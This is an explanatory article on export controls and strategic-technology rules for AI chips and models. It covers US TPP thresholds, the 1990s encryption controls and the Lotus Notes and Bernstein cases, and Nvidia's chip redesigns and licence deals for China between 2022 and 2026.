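# Strategic-technology status, export controls and the market access and political strategy of AI firms

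## How governments classify AI as strategic, and the rules that follow

A strategic technology is one that a government believes it should control because it is important to national security or economic power. The United States has treated advanced AI chips this way since at least 2022, and it is starting to treat the models trained on them the same way. China and the European Union also include AI on their own lists of strategic technologies. Even when a company that designs such a chip or trains such a model has a willing customer, its own government may forbid the sale abroad, or a foreign government may keep the product out. Any government may also refuse to buy the product for its own use. The company's market access, meaning its legal and practical ability to sell to a given country or class of customer, therefore depends partly on officials, and firms spend money and effort trying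 to influence those officials' decisions.

The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, earlier tied export licences for computers to computing speed and had to replace the measure as machines improved. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made one such change. It replaced a measure in millions of theoretical operations per second with one in trillions of weighted floating-point operations per second. BIS writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, and its AI rules also use computing performance to decide which individual chips to control.

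### What makes a technology strategic

Governments look for military use alongside civilian use, for a small number of suppliers, and for the lack of an easy substitute.

BIS set out the military argument at length in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced the current yardstick for AI chips. Models trained on advanced chips, officials wrote, could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and logistics, and help with target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. The same chips also recommend films and answer customers' questions, so a restriction aimed at an army lands on shops and hospitals too. Officials sometimes try to separate the two by purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of November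 2026 on foreign data centres, they exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software with which online shops and social networks rank products and posts, because they judged the threat from it to be smaller. (Under Executive Order 14434, American official texts now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The technology is the same.)

A government can withhold only what it or an ally controls, and AI hardware fits that condition unusually well. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train large models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The United States applies its export law to chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rules, which cover certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology or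 software. Without these rules, the controls would miss many of the chips they are meant to cover, since a chip can ship from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia without passing through the United States.

Whether substitutes are available is harder to judge. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Emerging Technology Division* page, the division assesses how mature a technology is, how far the United States leads in it, how its supply chain works, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. If they can, a control only moves the sale to a competitor. When BIS asked for comments on its first AI chip rule, issued in October 2022, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls.

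A chip's usefulness depends on its software as well as its listed speed. A comparison in Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, against 148 trillion for Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market. Chinese cloud companies still bought the H20 in large numbers, because their programs ran on Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and the chip performed better in practice than domestic ones. The H20 had this advantage at the time of the comparison, but could lose it once enough programmers rewrite their code for other platforms.

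### The lists and the statutes

Congress gave the American process its present form in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President must run a standing process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with others, identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" that certain older categories do not already cover. This was section 1758 of the Act, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these "1758 technologies" on its *Emerging Technologies* page.

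Identifying a technology under the Export Control Reform Act does not itself restrict exports, because BIS must then add controls. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, the Act wrote long-standing policy into statute and did not oblige BIS to change existing licence requirements. In November 2018, BIS opened a 30-day period for comments on which emerging technologies mattered, which a note on the legal news site Mondaq described as a preliminary step. The consultation placed no new restrictions on exporters of machine-learning software.

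The binding controls are in the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations. Each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods (D would mean software and E technology, in the sense of know-how). An entry describes the item, gives the reason for control and lists the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS's main reason for controlling 3A090 items is "regional stability". The most consequential American control on AI hardware therefore does not depend on the 1758 label, and a government can restrict an item without first formally finding it strategic.

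Being on the list doesn't always have much effect, either. Entry 4E091 covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. BIS added it in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and deleted it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issue a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. A technology's listing itself determines which export rules apply. Prohibited technology may not leave the country. To export restricted technology, a company needs approval before it holds substantive talks with a foreign buyer, and then a licence once the parties have signed. A revision in August 2020 added AI-based interactive interfaces and systems that use people's data to push personalised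 content to them to the restricted list. Because the entries cover know-how, they can delay the sale of a company as well as the shipment of a product.

The European Union identifies strategic technologies in one document and controls their export through another. In October 2023 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that listed ten critical technology areas and selected four for urgent risk assessment: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. Its criteria were how far a technology transforms other sectors, how easily it moves between civil and military use, and how easily it could be used to violate human rights. Export licensing is governed by the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, whose annex lists controlled goods, software and technology. National authorities grant or refuse most licences, and they can also require one for an unlisted item when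 they have reason to think it will serve certain military purposes.

| Instrument | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|
| Section 1758 identification (United States, 2018) | None until BIS writes a control |
| Commerce Control List (United States) | Exporter needs a licence for the destinations in the entry |
| Catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies (China) | Export ban, or approval and a licence |
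| Critical technology areas (EU, 2023) | Risk assessment only |
| Dual-Use Regulation (EU, 2021) | Exporter needs a licence to send the item out of the EU |

### Where a state can stop a sale

The exporting state has the most developed tools, and the basic one is the licence. In the United States, an exporter describes the item, the buyer and the use to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments and then grants or refuses the licence. Much depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, they start from approval, and in case-by-case review they have no default. In the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to AI chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The presumption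 also covered companies headquartered in those places or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. Most other destinations on the list got a presumption of approval.

A government can open or close a market by changing its licence review policy, without changing any technical threshold. Case-by-case review is better for applicants than a presumption of denial, but it also lets officials attach conditions or decide two similar applications differently. BIS chose case-by-case review for the data-centre licences in its November 2026 rule. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips already needed licences for about forty countries by then, and the rule added more.

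BIS can bypass the control list by sending one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a licence is now required. One legal basis, described by the law firm Mayer Brown in a 2026 article on Mondaq, is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It allows BIS to inform a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule includes a similar power over chips that might end up in restricted data centres. A letter is quick because it needs no comment period and no technical definition that rivals and lawyers can dispute. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a near-identical product may keep selling until it gets a letter too. Mayer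 Brown points to a more public alternative, a holding category on the control list known as 0Y521, where BIS could publish technical parameters for every developer to read.

Under American law, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. When a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is a foreign citizen, the disclosure counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt from this rule. Published information and fundamental research also fall outside the rules, as BIS confirmed in 2023 after a commenter asked about teaching Chinese students at American universities. AI companies hire engineers from many countries, so a control on technology can limit which employees may open which files. It is disputed whether a foreigner who only uses a model over a network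 has received an export.

The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whom American officials have reasonable cause to believe act against the national security or foreign policy of the United States. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, often everything subject to American export law, and how officials will review applications, often with a presumption of denial. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them. A chip too slow to be controlled under 3A090 can still need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List.

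An importing state can restrict foreign AI without export controls by banning a named app or service, forbidding its companies to deal with a foreign supplier, or setting conditions for entry that the supplier cannot or will not meet. In the United States, a 2019 executive order allows the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. China requires many public generative AI services to register with its internet regulator, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI products. These requirements also apply to domestic firms, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is protecting its citizens or its industry.

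As a customer, a government can choose another supplier like any other buyer, but a procurement exclusion can also extend to contractors, who must then keep the excluded supplier's product out of their government work. A contractor that has built the software into its daily tools may have to remove it throughout the company, because two separate systems cost more than one. Two American supply-chain statutes provide for such exclusions. The exclusions do not affect sales to private customers who do no government work, though those customers may wonder whether the government knows of a problem with the product.

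### Total processing performance

A control on chips has to draw a line between a games console and a machine for training frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The 2023 rule draws it with total processing performance, or TPP. A chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, over and over, and the rule counts each such step as two operations:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

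Manufacturers usually publish the product of the first two factors as trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers). TPP is that figure times the bit length. Including the bit length corrects for chips running faster on shorter numbers. Otherwise, a seller could choose the format that kept a chip below the threshold. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800. In its example, a chip that just reaches the threshold performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

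Nvidia's H100 is well over the threshold. Its data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros in the data, and the rate without it is half, according to a footnote. BIS counts the rate without the shortcut, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or 3.3 times the threshold. The data sheet's 16-bit figure, also halved, gives the same result (989.5 × 16). The H20 runs at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half the threshold.

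That would leave the H20 a lot of room if 4,800 were the only line, and it isn't. BIS added a second quantity, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The aim was to stop buyers from assembling a forbidden chip's power out of many small ones. Cut an H100 into quarters and each piece has a TPP of 3,958, safely under 4,800, but its density is the same as before. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of these conditions:

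- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

The rule splits the chips into a stricter and a milder tier. Exporters could send many of the milder tier's chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 19.4. The H20 uses a cut-down version of the same silicon, and dividing its performance score of 2,368 by 814 gives a density of 2.9, the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The H20's score is 32 points, or just over one per cent, below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about a tenth below the density limit. Margins this narrow indicate that Nvidia designed the chip to stay under both limits.

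The lower thresholds also explain a discrepancy in the policy literature. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the permitted TPP, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar multiple for the H200. The multiple is only 3.3 against the 4,800 threshold. Both sources seem to use a baseline of 1,600, the TPP below which a chip is unrestricted whatever its density. That is defensible for a very dense chip, but the multiple will look wrong to readers who know only the 4,800 threshold.

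A weakness of TPP is that it measures arithmetic but not memory. A chip running a finished model to answer users' questions often has to wait for data from memory. The H20, the slowed-down export chip, moves 4.0 terabytes per second to and from its memory, more than the H100's 3.35. IFP notes that the H200 differs from the H100 only in having more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. A TPP threshold therefore restricts the training of large models much more than their use.

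BIS has since applied total processing performance (TPP) to whole data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule, under which a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives companies from China and other D:5 countries remote use of more than 12 million aggregate TPP. If the aggregate is the sum of the chips' TPP, 758 H100s or 5,068 H20s would exceed that threshold.

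### What a firm can do about it

A firm's best response depends on how the government has written the rule. If the rule sets a numerical limit, the firm can build the best product that stays under it. BIS then adds further limits, as it did with density, or sends a letter that names the product, which leaves nothing to design around. When a rule depends on location, the firm can move its goods, staff or legal seat. BIS included the headquarters test in the 2023 rule because Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Customers could also rent chips abroad over a network, since BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with the new data-centre rule.

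Companies often lobby on export rules that are already in force. BIS frequently issues "interim final" rules, which take effect before it collects comments, and argues that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. In 2023 it granted some of industry's requests, replacing a vague catch-all clause with nine specific entries and clarifying how to calculate a chip's performance, but in the same document it extended the controls to more chips and more countries. In the formal proceeding, then, companies got clearer rules but failed to narrow their scope. Their requests in private meetings are less well documented.

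In the United States, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee to process a licence application, so a government that wants money in return for permission has to take it in some other form. Promises of investment or jobs raise fewer legal questions. A firm can also change its conduct by checking customers more closely, adding safeguards to a model or accepting contract terms it had refused. This works if the government objected to the firm's conduct, but does little if it objected to the firm's nationality.

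Export controls are hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company has to argue instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Exclusions from government procurement are easier to challenge. A firm can also leave the market, either because it has no other options or because meeting the terms of staying would cost more than the sales are worth. Returning is difficult because customers who switched to another supplier will have rewritten their software for the new one.

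## Encryption software in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States controlled most encryption software as a munition, and in January 2000 it lifted most of the restrictions. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can read it. Businesses needed it once they began sending orders and payments over the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had a reason to limit its spread.

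The State Department ran the munitions list and took the NSA's advice on cryptography. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that an exporter needed an individual licence naming the product and the customer, and that approval could take weeks or months. Firms that sold through resellers often didn't know who the customer was. The munitions law also made no allowance for foreign substitutes, although the Commerce Department considered them for goods on its own list. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

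In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of cryptographic software, agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of at most 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month.

The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

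### The Lotus Notes arrangement

Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, sold Notes, a program for email and shared documents, in a North American edition and an international edition with weaker encryption. By 1995 foreign buyers were complaining that 40-bit keys were no longer secure. Lotus negotiated with the NSA, and in January 1996 it began shipping an international edition with 64-bit keys, the same length as in the North American edition.

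*Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) is Lotus's published account of how the scheme worked. Kaufman designed security features for Notes at Iris Associates, the Lotus unit that developed Notes.

1. Notes picks a random 64-bit key for each item it has to keep confidential.
2. It encrypts 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government. Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.
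3. It attaches the locked bits, called the Workfactor Reduction Field, to the encrypted message.
4. The recipient's copy of Notes recomputes the field and refuses to open the message if the field is missing or wrong. To get rid of it, users would have to alter the software at both ends.

The NSA could decrypt the 24 bits and search for the remaining 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which took 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as much work. A computer that needed a month to find the 40 bits would need about 1.4 million years to find all 64.

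That comparison makes the 64-bit key look stronger than it was, because computers were getting faster. In late 1997, *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997) reported that a fast computer could break a 40-bit key in several seconds. If it took five seconds, the same machine would need about two years and eight months to break a 64-bit key, and a few hundred such machines would need days. The scheme protected customers well against ordinary criminals, but less well against a foreign intelligence service with a large budget. Kaufman explained that Lotus hadn't asked for longer keys because the cryptographic software it licensed from another company supported keys of at most 64 bits.

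Lotus gained permission to export a product that was much harder for anyone but the US government to break. The export rules did not change, and Lotus continued to oppose them. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution". Another press report, which circulated online as *Ozzie Apes Jim Clark, Fix Is In to Cave and Cry* (1996), left open whether Lotus would sell more software as a result. In that report, a Yankee Group analyst called the idea a good stopgap but said looser export rules mattered more.

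Many foreign customers learned of the arrangement only when the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published Laurin and Froste's article in November 1997. Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including the 349 members of parliament and 15,000 employees of the tax agency. Neither the defence department's head of data security nor parliament's director had known about the NSA's access. The director said that the keys to sensitive Swedish information should not be in the hands of the US government or anyone else. The about 60 companies that had answered a Swedish business association's survey firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which American authorities had access or what rules governed that access.

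The newspaper and a Lotus vice president it quoted said that key bits were "deposited" with the American government. Kaufman described a system in which Lotus deposited nothing, because each message carried 24 bits of its own key. This offered customers little reassurance, since the NSA could read an intercepted message without asking Lotus for anything.

Kaufman (1999), in *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, replied to critics that the NSA key had never been a secret. Lotus had issued a press release about it, and he had posted the text online himself. He called the scheme the best deal Lotus could get, as secure against the US government as any legal export and more secure against everyone else. He was right about that, but the Swedish officials objected to a foreign government having any special access, regardless of how Notes compared with other American exports. They also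 had not heard about the announcement at a conference in San Francisco.

### The campaign against the controls

The government wanted similar access to other companies' products. In 1993 it had proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system for which federal agencies would hold the keys, but few adopted it. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study that Congress had requested. Many of the sixteen panel members were former officials, and thirteen had security clearances. The panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, although opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the administration. It recommended making products with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard easy to export.

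In November 1996, President Clinton transferred most encryption products from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the encryption market's importance to the American economy. The accompanying executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), removed much of the benefit exporters might have expected from the move. Commerce could consider whether foreign rivals sold comparable products, but did not have to, and the Justice Department got a vote on licences. Clinton also directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", meaning what it does on a computer, and to disregard its value as information. Diffie and Landau write that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work.

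The administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely in 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that lets authorities obtain the means to decrypt a message. It dropped that condition in September 1998, when many customers already wanted 128-bit encryption. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) also announced easier exports of encryption of any strength to certain industries.

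Software vendors told the National Research Council that they were at the mercy of licensing officials and had an incentive not to complain. Congress offered another route, as members began introducing bills in 1996 to reduce the executive's discretion over encryption exports. None of these bills, later known as SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption), had enough votes to override the President's promised veto, but support grew. In 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the floor of the House of Representatives.

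### Bernstein's lawsuit

In the 1990s, too, a constitutional claim was almost the only way to get a court to review an export decision, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). Daniel Bernstein made such a claim. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the State Department controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input into a short output of fixed length. He wrote Snuffle, a program that builds an encryption system around a hash function, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, and even the academic paper about it. After he sued, it dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

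Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, she argued, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that requires a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which courts accept only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules had almost none. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President. The rules gave officials no clear criteria, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

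The government replied that source code also makes a computer do something, and that it was regulating only this function. Fletcher answered that speech keeps its protection even if it also has a function. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it to encrypt their messages, not read it. That seems right for commercial software. Fletcher's ruling could hold even so, because she limited it to source code and gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that computers run.

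On 30 September 1999 the court decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, undoing the victory (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The rehearing never took place. The government issued new rules and asked the court to declare the case moot, and the court did.

### Why the government gave way

The Clinton administration announced new encryption export rules on 16 September 1999 and issued them the following January. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost everywhere. Companies first had to submit most products for a technical review, and could ship after 30 days if the bureau did not object. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Other sales to governments still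 needed a licence, and the embargo on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after emailing the bureau the code's web address. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, which removed a deemed-export problem.

Lotus replaced six regional versions of Notes with one "Global" edition, according to a customer notice, madicon's *US export regulation changes* (2000).

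Lobbying through Congress best explains the timing and form of the change. The administration acted when a similar bill was about to reach the House floor, and by changing the regulations itself, it kept the power to change them again. Vice President Gore was also running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The technology news site CIOL reported at the time that observers saw the change as an attempt to get ahead of Congress and the courts, under growing pressure from industry before the 2000 election. The promised veto of the bill counts against the idea that Congress forced the change, though a veto would have been awkward for Gore.

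Bernstein's case explains less of the relaxation of export controls. The government had lost the case in May, and the open-source provision directly addressed his complaint. But Fletcher's opinion did not cover the object code that Microsoft or Lotus sold, so it gave the administration no legal reason to relax controls on their products.

Foreign competition alone had not been enough to loosen export controls in 1996, when Clinton told officials that they could disregard it. It mattered more once European governments acted together. Reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, had made them keener on strong encryption, and Kaufman complained that a European report on Echelon had brought up the Notes arrangement again. In its January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own encryption trade. The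 EU announced this in June, and the White House followed on 17 July. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000 then removed the 30-day wait for exports to EU members and eight other countries, a second step that was plainly a response to competition.

The free availability of encryption software weakened the export controls more slowly. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated him for over a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not object. The controls lasted several years after these events, so availability alone can't explain why they were relaxed, but it did make them less useful to the agencies that defended them. Diffie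 and Landau think the intelligence agencies had also lost interest, because officials were increasingly justifying the policy by the needs of the police. The rules still restricted the products that mattered most to the NSA, since equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail.

### What the precedent settles

The 1990s rules established in practice that the United States could control software exports even when nothing physical crossed a border. Under the regulations that Bernstein challenged, posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the poster took precautions. Neither Congress nor the courts ended the government's power to control software this way. Officials relaxed the rules by regulation and could tighten them the same way.

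The case did not settle how far the First Amendment limits such controls. The withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion binds no court. *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia, still treats the 1997 district court ruling as the leading case on encryption, but that ruling also concerned source code. Model weights look more like object code, since a computer uses them directly and people can barely read them. Researchers who publish weights for others to study would have a stronger free-speech claim than a company that sells access to a closed model. That difference matters for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

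Fletcher also noted that courts might allow a prior restraint on publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government had not made this argument about Snuffle, but it might well make it about a frontier model.

The commercial lesson is harder to apply to chips, because nobody can copy an H100 the way they could copy encryption software. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a programmer in any country could type it in.

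## Nvidia and the Chinese market, 2022 to 2026

After 2022 Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its chips for China to fit American export limits, which the US government kept changing. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the company sell China the H200, a far faster chip than the H20 it had been offering there. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. It kept most of the H200s out, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

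Nvidia had a lot to lose in China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the country's AI chip market had fallen to 50 per cent, from nearly 95 per cent at the start of Joe Biden's presidency, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. By October 2025 he said Nvidia's share was zero.

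### Designing around the limits

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the A100 and the new H100, its best chips for training AI models. A rule in October 2022 then applied the restriction to every company. It covered chips with both a score of at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results.

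Since the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to bring its chips below only one of the limits. It cut the interconnect bandwidth to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and the H800. They computed as fast as the originals in the number formats used for AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the slower connections. The lower bandwidth therefore made extra work for Chinese developers but did not keep them from training a competitive model.

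In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion for its export controls. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded it. BIS also added the density limits to stop Nvidia and others from designing products to fall just below a threshold, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a computing score 85 per cent lower than the H100's but restored the full interconnect bandwidth, which the export rules no longer counted. The H20's faster memory suited it to running trained models, and demand for that was growing as developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

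| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | American restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | August 2022 letter, October 2022 rule |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | August 2022 letter, October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 letter |
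| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | October 2023 rule, eased in January 2026 |

In April 2025 BIS wrote to Nvidia again, requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had left both high because the 2023 rule did not cover them. The company then prepared another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with slower and cheaper memory.

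Each redesign gave Nvidia one to two years of sales. The pattern had a drawback for the US government, because Chinese companies could legally stock up on each version before the next restriction took effect.

### A licence in return for a share of revenue

Nvidia had built up a stock of H20s and ordered more, and it had no other large market for them. It warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded $4.5 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025 after finding other uses for some of the materials. It also lost $2.5 billion in H20 sales that quarter.

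Huang urged Trump and his officials in person to allow sales. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences and that it hoped to resume deliveries soon, according to a Greek report by Liberal.gr based on CNBC's coverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the United States should sell China enough to make Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

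In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for permission to sell the chip there. Its American rival AMD would do the same for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it.

The government earned very little from this. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 million. The arrangement mattered more as a precedent. In April officials treated the H20 as a danger to national security, but by August they were licensing the same chip in return for money. One can defend both decisions, for instance by arguing that the original danger was small, but then the licence requirement looks like something to bargain with.

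### The terms for the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits, as The Indian Express notes.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has linked the decision to Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom. He said the approval came "within a couple of months" of the donation, according to CNA's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang accused of 'willful blindness' after US Congress grilling*. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the donation and that he considered it an honour to contribute, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The timing alone does not prove an exchange. Nvidia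 had been lobbying for access for months, and Trump had already openly sold permission in August. Huang also said he had regularly deleted his chat messages on messaging apps, including those with the president, so investigators may find little written evidence either way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These ceilings are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS also limited the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. This prevented Nvidia from designing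 a new chip to fit just under the ceilings, as it had done with the H20.

Applicants must also accept several other conditions, the first of which protects American buyers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity needed to make chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. This matters to American AI companies because they compete for TSMC's output. The certification is hard to check because it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made.

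BIS caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, to ensure that China's computing capability does not overtake America's. But the cap compares numbers of the same model, so it is a poor measure of the overall balance. American companies have mostly moved on to newer chips, and China could receive half as many H200s as the United States without coming near half of American computing power. The cap also still allows many chips. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited by Reuters. To ship them all, the two companies would need to sell about 1.8 million in the United States.

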